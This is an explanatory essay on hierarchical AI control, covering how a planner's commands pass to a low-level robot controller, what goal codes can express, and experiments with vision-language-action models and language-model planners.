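# Whether a low-level controller carries out a high-level planner's intentions

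## What passes between a planner and a controller

Hierarchical control splits an AI system into two levels. The upper level, the planner, chooses what should happen next. The lower level, the controller, turns that choice into actions, such as joint movements for a robot, steps through a maze or edits to a file. The planner sends the controller a command, and in many systems the controller sends back a report. This exchange is the handoff. Researchers also call the planner a manager, a high-level policy or an orchestrator, and the controller a worker, a low-level policy, an executor or a sub-agent. Machine learning researchers were already working with the idea in the early 1990s, and robot builders now use it to connect large language models to robots' arms and legs.

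Even when a planner picks a sensible next step and a controller moves smoothly and competently, the handoff between them can fail, so that the result the planner intended never happens.

### Two policies and a command

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A policy is a rule that assigns, in each state of the world, a probability to every available action. A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action to score it. A discount, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

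$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

A two-level system has two policies in place of one:

$$g \sim \pi_{\text{hi}}(g \mid s), \qquad a \sim \pi_{\text{lo}}(a \mid s, g)$$

The planner takes the state *s* as input and samples a command *g*. At each step, the controller samples an action *a* based on the current state and *g*. The command stays fixed until the planner samples again.

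Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a clean instance of this for a simulated four-legged robot that has to push blocks aside or use one as a bridge. Their planner issues a new goal every *c* steps. The goal is a displacement: it tells the controller to bring the body and limbs from their present position $s_t$ to $s_t + g_t$. After each step the controller receives the reward

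$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

which is the distance still left to the commanded position, with a minus sign. The planner receives the environment's own reward, added up over the *c* steps, for such things as getting nearer to a target location. So the two levels learn from different numbers, and the controller's number contains nothing about the target.

### Managers, options and goals

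Three older lines of work each used a different form of command. Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, arranged learners as managers and sub-managers. They divided a maze into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again, with a manager for every region. A manager could order the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the present region. In a 32-by-32 maze, the hierarchy learned more slowly at first than an ordinary single-level learner because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but later overtook it.

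The sub-managers in this scheme begin with no understanding of their orders. Each one learns to maximise its own reward under whatever order is in force, and Dayan and Hinton concluded that the meaning of an order, for the part that receives it, is simply the way it influences that part's choices. That is a useful definition to keep hold of, since it applies just as well to a sentence sent to a robot. They also hid information on purpose: a sub-manager sees its own order and not the task that its manager received from above. Everything the lower level learns about the purpose has to come through the command. (They hid rewards too, paying sub-managers for obedience alone.)

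Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option, or packaged skill, as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the skill may start, π is the inner policy that picks the actions, and β is a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the inner policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, the stopping rule ends the skill once the door is open, and the start set contains only states with a door in them. A command is then the choice of one option from a list. The designer doesn't need the inner policy to work outside the start set, so a robot's routine for docking with its battery charger, for example, can assume that the charger is in sight.

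A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal as an input along with the current state, so one policy can serve many goals without a list. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, gave an early algorithm for goals that change while the learner is at work. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single function to estimate future reward for any pair of state and goal, so that experience with some goals carries over to others. The robot of Nachum and colleagues uses this type of controller. The drawback is that the policy accepts any *g* in the right format, including goals unlike any in its training.

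The goal can also be a latent code, a learned vector whose effect on the controller is determined by training. It need not correspond to a state that a person could recognise. *From LLMs to Actions* (2024) describes a robot system in which a language model writes a short description of an action followed by a special marker. The low-level policy receives the model's internal vector for that marker as its goal.

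### Language models as planners

In most current robot systems with a planner and a controller, the controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA takes camera images, readings of the robot's own joints and a command in words, and outputs a short sequence of motor actions, which *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) and other work call an action chunk. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large language model it had trained to produce robot actions directly. A hierarchical VLA adds a second, higher-level model that uses the scene and the user's request to generate the next instruction, such as "put the red mug on the plate".

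Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, showed that such systems fit the options scheme fairly well. The VLA is the inner policy, the upper model chooses an option by writing a phrase, and a stopping rule (a timer or a success detector) returns control to the upper model. However, their control loop lacks the start set included in the original definition of an option. The planner may send any phrase in any situation, and the loop does not check whether the controller can begin on it from the robot's current state.

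A planner can also call tools. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removed the VLA from a humanoid robot and let OpenAI's GPT Astra call ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. Each call returned its outcome to the model. The robot tidied a kitchen it had not seen before. The same pattern occurs without a robot. A language model with a research question may send a brief as its command to a second language model, a sub-agent, which searches, reads and returns a summary as its report.

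### Why builders split the system

The most obvious reason to separate a planner from a controller is speed. A large model is slow, and a moving arm needs corrections many times a second. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that their first planner took 1,094 milliseconds to generate one plan for a two-armed robot, longer than the motion it specified would last. The arms waited 71% of the time. A faster way of generating plans cut the delay to 125 milliseconds. The problem would be far worse if the large model also had to produce every motor command. With a split, the planner and the controller can each run at their own rate.

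Skills can also be reused, so a robot that can open doors does not have to relearn how for each errand. They also simplify the planner's problem. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out that hundreds of elementary steps may be reduced to a handful of decisions. They also acknowledge that a fixed set of skills can exclude the best behaviour. For example, a door that sticks may need a push and a jiggle that the door-opening skill does not include.

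The third reason is that two separate models can each learn from the data that suits them. VLAs learn mainly from short recordings of robot motion, which are easy to collect, and Hu and colleagues observe that they struggle with long tasks as a result. Training a vision-language model on motor data also tends to damage its existing reasoning ability. But models trained separately may not learn much about each other, so the planner's predictions of how the controller will respond to a phrase may be little better than guesses.

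### Intention, command and outcome

Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the table after dinner, and a half-full glass of water stands near the edge. The planner sends the controller the command "move the glass to the sink". It selected that command so that the glass would end up in the sink, unbroken, with no water on the floor and one fewer thing on the table. That result is the intention. The command is only the six words, and the outcome is whatever then happens to the glass.

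When a planner predicts the consequences of its commands, its intention is the predicted result that made the chosen command score best. The term does not imply that a neural network has wishes. When a planner learned from reward alone, its intention is not explicitly recorded, and an observer has to infer it from what usually followed the command in training. A language model's reasoning often includes a purpose, which helps identify the intention but may be incomplete.

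Between the intention and the outcome there are at least six places where things go wrong:

1. The command cannot express the intention. If the format allows only a target position for the glass, "without spilling" has nowhere to go.
2. The controller cannot do it. The glass has a thin stem, and the training recordings showed only mugs.
3. The controller ignores the command. In training the plates always went first, so the arm reaches for a plate.
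4. The command goes out of date. A guest picks up the glass for a last sip, and the arm closes on the spot where it stood.
5. The controller meets the letter of the command and misses its purpose. The glass arrives in the sink, upside down over a phone that someone had left there, or in pieces.
6. The report back is wrong. The gripper closes on air, the controller reports a successful grasp, and the planner goes on to the cutlery.

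The outcome alone seldom shows which of these occurred. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, discuss a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may be stale, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the motion may have come too late, and telling these causes apart takes evidence from inside the system. They add that correct motions do not prove a task complete. A robot can make all the movements of washing a cup, but someone or something must still check that the cup is clean.

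Economists study a related difficulty as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal (a client, a shareholder) delegates work to an agent who has other interests and whose effort is hard to observe. A controller is also often hard to observe, but most of the failures above arise without competing interests, from a narrow channel, a gap in training or a late message. A closer parallel is the distinction AI safety researchers draw, within a single trained system, between outer alignment, which concerns whether the training objective captures what the designers intended, and inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective. Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), traces both terms to the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The step from intention to command resembles outer alignment, and the step from command to behaviour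 resembles inner alignment. The parallel is limited because designers settle a training objective beforehand, while a planner may change its command every second. A controller that has fully learned the objective "reach the commanded state" can still fail to achieve what the planner intended if that state was wrong, unreachable or slightly out of date.

### Two tests of fidelity

One way to test whether behaviour depends on the command is to change only the command, keeping the scene and the instruction the same, and see whether the actions change. A second test is to compare the outcome with what the planner expected, rather than with the literal command, because the command's wording can mislead. For example, a planner trained with a controller that always stops short may learn to name a point slightly beyond the sink, and the pair will work well even though the controller never reaches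 that point.

The usual score for a robot is task success, the share of attempts in which the table ends up clear. It answers neither question. For the first, the reason is visible in the algebra. Hu and colleagues write the behaviour of the whole system as an average over the commands the planner might send, which in the simpler notation above is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_g \pi_{\text{hi}}(g \mid s)\, \pi_{\text{lo}}(a \mid s, g)$$

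If the controller acts the same way whatever *g* is, the planner's probabilities sum to one and drop out, so only the controller determines the action. If that controller is good at clearing tables, the score will be high even though the planner contributed nothing. This can easily happen, since many controllers see the camera images and the user's original request as well as the command (Dayan and Hinton's sub-managers, by design, did not see the larger task). In Xie and colleagues' first waypoint system, erasing the commanded endpoint had little effect on task success.

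Repeated attempts hide mismatches of the second kind. Suppose the controller puts the glass where the planner expected 70% of the time, and the planner looks again after each failure and repeats the command up to twice. If the attempts are independent and a miss does no lasting harm, the glass reaches the sink in 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, of cases. The 97% success rate hides the fact that the controller misses three commands in ten, which matters when a miss can break the glass.

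Neither success nor failure at a task reliably shows whether the controller carried out the planner's intentions. If the planner mistakes a glass for rubbish and tells the controller to put it in the bin, a controller that does so has followed the command and carried out the planner's intention, even though the robot has failed the task. Retraining the controller to avoid such failures would teach it to disregard its commands.

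## What a goal code can and cannot express

A planner that sends goals needs a format for them. The designers of the block-pushing robot described earlier chose displacements by hand. If the robot's main sensor is a camera, a complete target state is an entire image, and the planner would have to produce every pixel of it. Many systems instead use a representation function *f*, which turns a state *s* into a short list of numbers. The planner sends a point *g* in the space of those numbers. This point is the goal code, and the controller's reward after each step is

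$$r = -D(f(s'), g)$$

where *s'* is the new state and *D* is a distance. The state enters this reward only through *f*. If two states have the same *f*, they earn the same reward under every possible *g*, so the planner has no way to ask for one over the other.

Suppose the state of a cup on a table consists of its position *x*, in centimetres, and *u*, which is 1 if the cup is upright and 0 if it lies on its side. Let f(x, u) = x, so that *f* keeps only the position. The planner wants the state (40, 1) and sends *g* = 40. The reward is 0 for a cup at 40, whether it is upright or on its side, and −1 for an upright cup at 39. A controller that has to choose between a quick shove that leaves the cup on its side at 40 and a careful push that leaves it upright at 39 will therefore learn to shove. The planner cannot specify that the cup should be upright by sending a different value of *x*.

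Target images have the same weakness, though it is harder to notice. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026) trained a planner that generates images for a robot arm to match. They point out that an image leaves out part of the state, so the arm can match the image without completing the task. For instance, an image of a closed jar doesn't show whether the lid is screwed tight.

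### How much reward a code can cost

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a limit on the damage. Their analysis starts from a mapping Ψ, which takes the current state and a goal code and returns the behaviour that the controller will carry out for the next *c* steps. Normally this is the behaviour with the highest expected reward:

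$$\Psi(s_t,g)=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{c}\gamma^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-D(f(s_{t+k}),g)\big]$$

Ψ maps each code to one behaviour, and the planner cannot use a behaviour that has no code. Changing *f* changes the controller's rewards, and so changes which behaviours are available.

The cost of a menu is the reward that the best possible planner loses by having to order from it. Nachum and colleagues compare that planner with an unrestricted one, which may pick any *c*-step behaviour directly:

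$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi)=\sup_{s}\big[V^{*}(s)-V^{*}_{\text{hier}}(s)\big]$$

Here *V* is the expected discounted sum of the environment's own rewards, and the supremum picks out the worst starting state.

Their first theorem covers the simplest case, a new goal at every step. Suppose that for every state and every action there is some code that leads to nearly the same effect. "Nearly" means that the two distributions over the next state differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. Then

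$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi)\le C\varepsilon,\qquad C=\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The code doesn't have to reproduce the action itself, only its effect.

The constant is the product of two factors. At each step, the restricted system has a probability of at most ε of ending up somewhere the unrestricted one would not have gone. Once they diverge, their values can differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the difference between the best and worst possible futures. Summing the discounted probabilities of divergence over all later steps multiplies ε by the other factor, γ/(1−γ).

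With $R_{\max}$ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound depends heavily on the planning horizon, which γ sets. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8, a useful guarantee when values range from −10 to 10, a span of 20. At γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 198 and values span 200, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The bound is informative only if ε is below (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99. Long tasks need a γ close to 1, so the bound is weakest for the tasks hierarchies are meant to handle.

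Goals that last *c* steps tighten the guarantee only if the mismatch grows less than proportionally with the number of steps, for example because the controller corrects its errors along the way. In the general theorem, ε is a weighted average of the mismatches after one step, two steps and so on up to *c*, with extra weight on the last, and the constant simplifies to $2\gamma R_{\max}/[(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^c)]$. With γ = 0.99, *c* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 20.7 out of 200, but this requires the weighted average over all ten steps to stay at 0.01. If the mismatch instead grows by 0.01 per step, the average is about 0.096 and the bound is 198, the same as for one-step goals with a mismatch of 0.01.

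The theorem is also stricter than many tasks require. If the controller always topples the cup, no code reproduces the effect of the careful push, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. But if the reward depends only on the cup's position, toppling it loses no reward. Because the theorem has to hold for every reward up to $R_{\max}$, a small ε guarantees a small loss but isn't necessary for one.

### Training a representation from the bound

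Nachum and colleagues turned the theorem into a recipe for learning *f*. They add a second network, φ, which takes the current state and the next *c* actions and predicts the code that those actions lead to. Together *f* and φ define a rough model of the world, in which a state is likely if its code lies near the predicted one. If this model is close to the real dynamics, and the controller picks the behaviour whose results best match the model, then that behaviour must have nearly the same effect as the original actions. (For the proof to go through, the controller's reward needs two correction terms besides the distance.)

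In training, the two networks minimise, for each later step *k*,

$$D\big(f(s_{t+k}),\hat g\big)+\log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\big[e^{-D(f(\tilde s),\,\hat g)}\big],\qquad \hat g=\varphi(s_t,a_t,\dots,a_{t+c-1})$$

The first term pulls the code of the state that actually followed towards the prediction. The second pushes the codes of states $\tilde s$, drawn at random from past experience, away from the prediction. Without the second term, *f* could map every state to the same point and score perfectly. The objective favours features that vary between states and can be predicted from the starting state and the actions. Whether a cup stays upright is such a feature, so the objective favours encoding it if the code has enough capacity.

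The theory requires a very accurate model. To guarantee ε = 0.01, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another) between the real dynamics and the model must be at most ε²/8, or 0.0000125, in every state and for every behaviour. In practice, the networks minimise an average over stored experience, which does not limit the worst case. The bound therefore motivates the method but gives no guarantee about the codes it learns.

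The codes worked well in simulation. In the tasks, a point or a four-legged "ant" had to go round a ⊃-shaped corridor, or the ant had to push blocks aside, into a chasm or to a target. Each code consisted of two numbers. In the harder versions, Nachum and colleagues replaced the robot's coordinates with a top-down picture of 5 by 5 pixels in three channels. They trained each system for 10 million steps, reported the median of 10 runs, and compared the results with those of a system that used the true *x* and *y* position as its code. Outside the simple point tasks, only the new codes came close to matching that system.

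One failed method used an autoencoder, which learns codes from which it can rebuild the whole observation. The autoencoder used up its capacity on details such as the speed of the ant's joints. Sending the whole observation as the goal also failed. The planner then has to choose a target value for every number, relevant or not.

In one experiment, the ant had to move a small block through the corridor. Four coordinates mattered, two for the ant and two for the block, but the goal code had only two numbers. The researchers shifted each pair of coordinates in the observation and measured how much the code changed. Near the start it responded somewhat to both pairs, and elsewhere it responded far more to the block. A planner using this code can specify where the block should go, but has little means of specifying where the ant should stand.

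### What a code may safely drop

Every useful code drops something, so designers need a way to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, define representation loss for the controller's side of the handoff. Let *S* be the state, *G* the true goal, *Z* its code and *A* the best action. The loss is the conditional mutual information

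$$I(A;G\mid S,Z)$$

which measures how much the true goal would still help to predict the best action for someone who already has the state and the code. They prove that the controller's error splits into a part that better training can remove and this term, which remains however long the training lasts.

In the simplest example, a robot steps left or right on a line of whole numbers, and the code is its distance to the goal, |s − g|. A program can compute exactly how long the trip will take from this code. But a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right both have the code 1, even though they need opposite actions. If the two goals are equally likely, the code loses one bit, which is all the information needed to choose between left and right.

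The example matters because a popular family of methods learns its codes by training a function to estimate future reward, which on this line depends only on distance. Hyeon and colleagues instead trained the code and controller together to predict actions. Success rose from 16% to 41% in a simulated task with three cubes, and from 5% to 53% in a cube task with camera input. Even with perfect subgoals in place of the planner's, controllers using the older codes still did much worse, so bad planning can't explain the gap. Sending the raw state, which has no representation loss, reached only 23% with three cubes, because the planner predicted its many irrelevant details poorly. A code therefore has to be easy for the planner to produce and complete enough for the controller.

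A distance-based code can be complete if it contains enough distances. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal by the travel time to it from every state, not just the current one. They prove that this description is sufficient for an optimal policy and that it discards noise that doesn't affect travel, such as a flickering lamp in the background. It would keep the cup's uprightness, because the travel time from an upright cup at 39 to an upright cup at 40 differs from the travel time to a cup lying at 40. Which is shorter depends on how easily cups topple. A learned approximation of these codes improved results across 20 simulated tasks.

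Controllers probably make little use of the distances, though. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used exact travel times in simulated mazes as goal codes, then replaced them with a fixed list of random numbers for each cell of the maze. In a large ant maze, the success rate was 30.0% with exact codes, 32.2% with learned codes and 31.9% with random ones. They concluded that the agents extract little more from a goal than its identity.

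This fits with the failure of |s − g|, a single distance that merges goals needing different actions. A random list avoids this because it gives each cell its own code. The codes' usefulness to a controller trained on them seems to depend on which goals they distinguish. However, the experiment had no planner and covered only navigation from known coordinates. Random codes also have a drawback for a planner, because a slightly wrong code produces an unrelated result, and the code for a cell missing from the training data gives the controller no information.

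### Content or identifier

The natural reading of a goal code is that it describes a state the controller should bring about. Nachum and colleagues instead read it as "an identifier to a low-level behavior", which the planner sends to activate that behavior. On their reading, the number 40 names whatever the controller does when it receives 40.

Their mathematics supports this reading. Sub-optimality depends only on which behaviours the codes can trigger. If the codes are shuffled, so that 40 now triggers what 75 used to trigger, the best achievable reward stays the same. A planner that has learned what each code does therefore loses nothing, even if the controller never reaches a commanded point, provided that some code triggers each behaviour it needs. For example, a controller might topple the cup when sent 40 but, when sent 43, creep forward and leave the cup upright at 40. With this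 particular controller, the planner can get an upright cup at 40 by sending 43, even though the position code has no coordinate for "upright".

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) argued in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a planner's goals should have meaning. Their planner learns which directions in a learned state space lead to reward, and the controller earns a bonus for moving in the commanded direction. They chose not to train both levels as one network because they thought this would strip the goals of "any semantic meaning". A version trained that way did significantly worse on Atari games, but it also lacked the bonus for following goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning.

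I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Content in a goal code helps during learning, because the controller can practise a distance or a direction before the planner knows how to use it. The view that the code is just an identifier describes what the planner and controller can achieve together once trained. The disagreement matters in practice when someone separates the planner from the controller or tries to interpret the messages between them.

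Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Hierarchically Decoupled Imitation for Morphological Transfer*, moved planners between simulated robot bodies. Every body used *x* and *y* positions as goals, and each controller had learned separately to reach them. The mismatch between bodies still hurt the planners' performance, especially in tasks that need precise control. A planner learns not to send goals that its own controller cannot reach, so its choices are tied to the body it trained with. Hejna and colleagues also note that two bodies can take different routes to the same point and disturb different things on the way. They improved the transfer by rewarding the new controller for moving so much like the old one that a classifier couldn't tell them apart, so that each goal produced movement more like what it had produced on the old body.

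Learned codes also work poorly with networks that weren't trained on them. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, joined the image encoder of one car-racing program to the controller of another. The encoder is not a planner, but the controller faces the same problem of reading codes from a network it never trained with. Even when the two programs differed only in their random seed, the combination scored 175. A linear map with a shift, fitted on matching pairs of observations, raised the score to 822. The same repair worked much less well in a lunar landing game, where Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small errors in the map lead to crashes. *R3L* (2024) instead describes each observation by its similarity to a shared set of reference observations. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural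 Manifolds* (2026) adds that these references drift while the encoder is still learning, unless a slow average steadies them.

The success of such a simple map is some evidence that the goal codes have content. The codes differed between the two networks but were arranged in much the same way, so a few matched examples were enough to translate the rest. If the codes had been random, a translator would have needed a separate entry for every goal.

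The planner in the earlier example names a point slightly beyond the sink because its controller always stops short. If an engineer repairs the controller so that it reaches every commanded point exactly, the next glass goes past the sink. The controller is more accurate, but the planner and controller together perform worse. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it compares planners under one fixed Ψ. The same problem arises whenever the controller is still learning alongside the planner.

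When *f* is still learning too, the code for a given state also changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tried to stabilize the code with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives similar outputs for nearby inputs. They treat the encoder's output as a noisy reading of the true code and use the probability-weighted average of the possible codes. In a task where an ant-like robot must push a block into a chasm to make a bridge, their code space hardly changed after 5 million steps, while the code spaces of two methods with deterministic codes remained unstable. Their method's performance also fell less than that of the other methods when they added random noise to the robot's position at every step.

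This makes the codes steadier but doesn't give the planner more of them to choose from, because the reward is still a distance between codes and whatever the encoder drops is still lost. Wang and colleagues also reused the encoder and controller on a second task with a new planner, which learned faster than a system built from scratch. The identifier reading predicts this result, since each code stayed paired with the same behaviour and the new planner only had to learn how to use the codes.

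Klissarov and colleagues hope that people will be able to follow and correct an agent's decisions at the level of "reach the stairs", though they acknowledge that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret. Goal codes with content seem to make this possible. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, Vezhnevets and colleagues looked up the later state that best matched each goal's direction, and found that the goals clustered on useful landmarks such as a ladder and a key.

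On the identifier reading, a goal code can mislead a supervisor, who will see the code 43 and expect the cup at 43 when it will stop at 40. Vezhnevets and colleagues used a more direct method in a submarine game. They held one goal fixed for a whole episode and recorded where the submarine went, and found that one goal sent it up for oxygen. Such a record shows what a code does, whatever the code appears to describe, but it applies only to the controller and situations tested, so the test has to be repeated whenever the controller changes.

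## Words, points, traces and learned vectors as robot commands

Most planners for robot arms send phrases. The pattern goes back to SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues built in 2022 and described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. SayCan has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". A language model estimates how likely each description is as the next step towards the user's request. A separate learned function estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's present state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

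$$k^{*}=\arg\max_{k}\; p(\text{description}_k \mid \text{request})\; p(\text{success}_k \mid \text{state})$$

The planner in Hi Robot (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) is a vision-language model that takes in camera images and the user's words, including objections made partway through a job. It writes the next command freely, rather than choosing from a list, for a VLA to act on. The planner can therefore give far more commands, but the system lacks SayCan's estimate of how likely each command is to succeed.

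In both systems, the planner can only command behavior that its controller has learned to associate with a phrase. Robot recordings usually come with one short label for the whole task, so a VLA may have learned to approach a carrot from the left without any training label describing that motion. Researchers have since tried commanding controllers with more specific phrases, marks on the camera image, waypoints in space and learned vectors.

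### One controller, many styles of command

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained a VLA to accept five basic styles of command, plus a sixth that mixes them, as in "move left from [x, y] to the carrot". Here are the five beside a latent code:

| Command | Example | What it carries | What it leaves out |
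|---|---|---|---|
| Task phrase | "put the carrot in the pot" | The final result | The steps, and which of two carrots |
| Subtask phrase | "reach for the carrot" | One step | Which of two carrots; it fails if the controller doesn't know the word |
| Atomic motion | "move left" | A direction, with no object names | Which object, and how far |
| Image point | "grasp at [x, y]" | An object or place, even an unfamiliar one | Depth, and how to approach |
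| Gripper trace | "move from [x₁, y₁] to [x₂, y₂]" | A path across the image | Depth, and the reason for the path |
| Latent code | A list of numbers | Whatever training made useful | A meaning that people or other planners can read |

The training data came from Bridge, a set of real recordings of a small robot arm with 38,000 task labels. Vision models located the objects and the gripper in each frame, and a program described the arm's movements in words. Google's Gemini 2.0 then split the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and used those coordinates and descriptions to restate each subtask in every command style. This produced nearly 2 million commands without any new robot data. During training, each frame was paired with one command drawn at random from its list, so the same movement appeared with many different descriptions. The controller never received the user's request alongside a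 finer command, which left it fewer ways to guess the task without using the command.

For the first test, a person took the planner's place, typing commands and clicking on the image to fill in coordinates. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands so that they couldn't steer the arm as if with a joystick. With every command style available, the person solved nearly 100% of the tasks, which included objects whose names never appear in the training data. When the person could use only one style at a time, the best style depended on the task. Points and traces worked best for unfamiliar objects, and atomic motions worked best when the task depended on left and right. Task and subtask phrases were reliable for familiar objects but weren't the best choice in any category. The near-perfect score is an upper bound because it depends on a human planner, but it shows that the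 controller already had the movements it needed and that some command could produce them.

Although atomic motions are vague commands, they were the best single style overall because the controller doesn't follow them literally. On "move left", an empty gripper usually moves left and down towards something it could pick up, and a gripper holding an object moves left and up towards a container. In the recordings, leftward movement nearly always served a purpose like these, so the controller learned the purpose along with the direction. This helps when there is one sensible target on the left, but if there are two, the arm may go for either.

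### When the planner sees the error and cannot fix it

Chen and colleagues then used Gemini 3.0 as the planner. It received the history of images and commands and issued a new command every 20 steps. In one condition it could send only subtask phrases, as in SayCan. In the other it could also send motions, points and combinations. The score was the average share of each multi-step task that the robot completed:

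| System | Task progress |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VLA with no planner | 48% |
| Planner limited to subtask phrases | 64% |
| Planner with several styles, no written reasoning | 78% |
| Planner with several styles and written reasoning | 84% |

The gap between 64% and 84% is about three standard errors, and the planner with more styles did better on all ten tasks. Gripper traces carry more information than points, but that planner did not have them because Gemini was poor at specifying them.

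The largest gap came in a task to put a screw on a plate, where progress was 30% with subtask phrases and 80% with the wider choice of commands. In one run with subtask phrases, the gripper started above a mushroom, with the screw and a corn cob nearby. The planner sent "grasp the screw", but the arm picked up the corn. The planner recognised the mistake, sent "release the corn", and repeated "grasp the screw". The arm picked up the corn again, then picked up the mushroom on the third and fourth attempts. The planner described the situation correctly throughout, but the controller couldn't recognise a screw and the planner had no other way to indicate it. Chen and colleagues suggest that "move up and left" would probably have worked. The ordinary VLA with no planner reached 60% on this task, so using a planner limited to subtask phrases was worse than using no planner.

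In a task with a hammer, the arm made the same kind of mistake, repeatedly reaching for a vegetable instead of the hammer, but the planner had a way to correct it. The planner noted that the gripper was too low and that the hammer was further to the right, and sent "move right and up to the hammer handle". With subtask phrases alone, it could only tell the arm to drop the wrong object and reach for the hammer, and the arm made the same mistake again.

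Extra command styles don't guarantee success either. In a scene with two bananas, a point command sent the arm to the wrong one, and the planner had to switch to a motion command. Most of the remaining failures came from the planner's poor knowledge of its controller. The planner might name the correct next step, but the controller would repeat a pattern from its training data and pick up the object it had just put down. A command to move away without grasping would have been better, but planners seldom discovered this.

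A planner can learn some of this in advance. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller vision-language model on the generated commands, with written reasons for each, and tested it on a different set of tasks. The success rate was 84.6%, compared with 50.5% for the same type of VLA without a planner. Without the written reasons, the rate fell to 66.7%, so a good part of the gain came from choosing better commands, not from the format alone.

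### Marks on the image and waypoints in space

*VP-VLA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws the command on the camera image instead of writing coordinates into a phrase. Its planner names the next object and its destination, and a segmentation model finds both. The controller receives an extra copy of the image, with a crosshair on the object and a box around the destination. In one test, a real robot had to put an egg into a given cell of a four-by-four carton. With a box that a person had drawn around the cell, it scored 91.25%, with partial credit for neighbouring cells. A controller that received phrases such as "line 2, column 4" scored 70.63%.

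Adding the marks alone barely raised the success rate in 24 simulated kitchen tasks, from 48.8% to 49.4%. The rate reached 53.8% when the controller was also trained to output the marks' coordinates at key moments. This is probably because the controller had made little use of the marks without that extra training, although the training may also have improved its general ability to judge location.

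Points and marks on a flat image leave out depth. In *GAE*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), the planner sends a few three-dimensional waypoints and a final gripper pose. The controller receives poses sampled from a smooth curve joining them, along with an uncoloured point cloud showing the shape of the surroundings. It gets no words or colours, so it could not tell a red mug from a blue one, and the planner has to make every such distinction. This division of work lets one controller serve many tasks. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 150,000 trajectories, froze it, and then fine-tuned only the planner.

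They also tried converting the curve directly into joint angles, without a learned controller. This worked for simple tasks in open space but did much worse overall, because small errors in the waypoints produced unstable or impossible motions and the arm could not avoid obstacles. A good controller therefore sometimes has to depart from the commanded path, which makes it harder to judge from the path alone whether the controller followed the command.

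### A vector in place of words

Some behaviour is hard to put into any of these formats. *From LLMs to Actions* gives the example of a dance, which a planner could hardly dictate step by step in words. Its method, Latent Codes as Bridges, instead passes the language model's internal vector, or embedding, for a special ACT token through a linear layer to the controller. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

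$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$$

Training uses three losses. The first measures errors in the robot's actions, and the second measures errors in the model's text. The third keeps the learned vector close to the one that CLIP, a frozen text encoder, assigns to a written description of the step. Gradients from the action errors can pass back through the vector and adjust the planner. They can't pass back through phrases, because picking a word is a discrete choice with no gradient. Training begins with the controller frozen, so that the planner first learns to produce vectors the existing controller can use.

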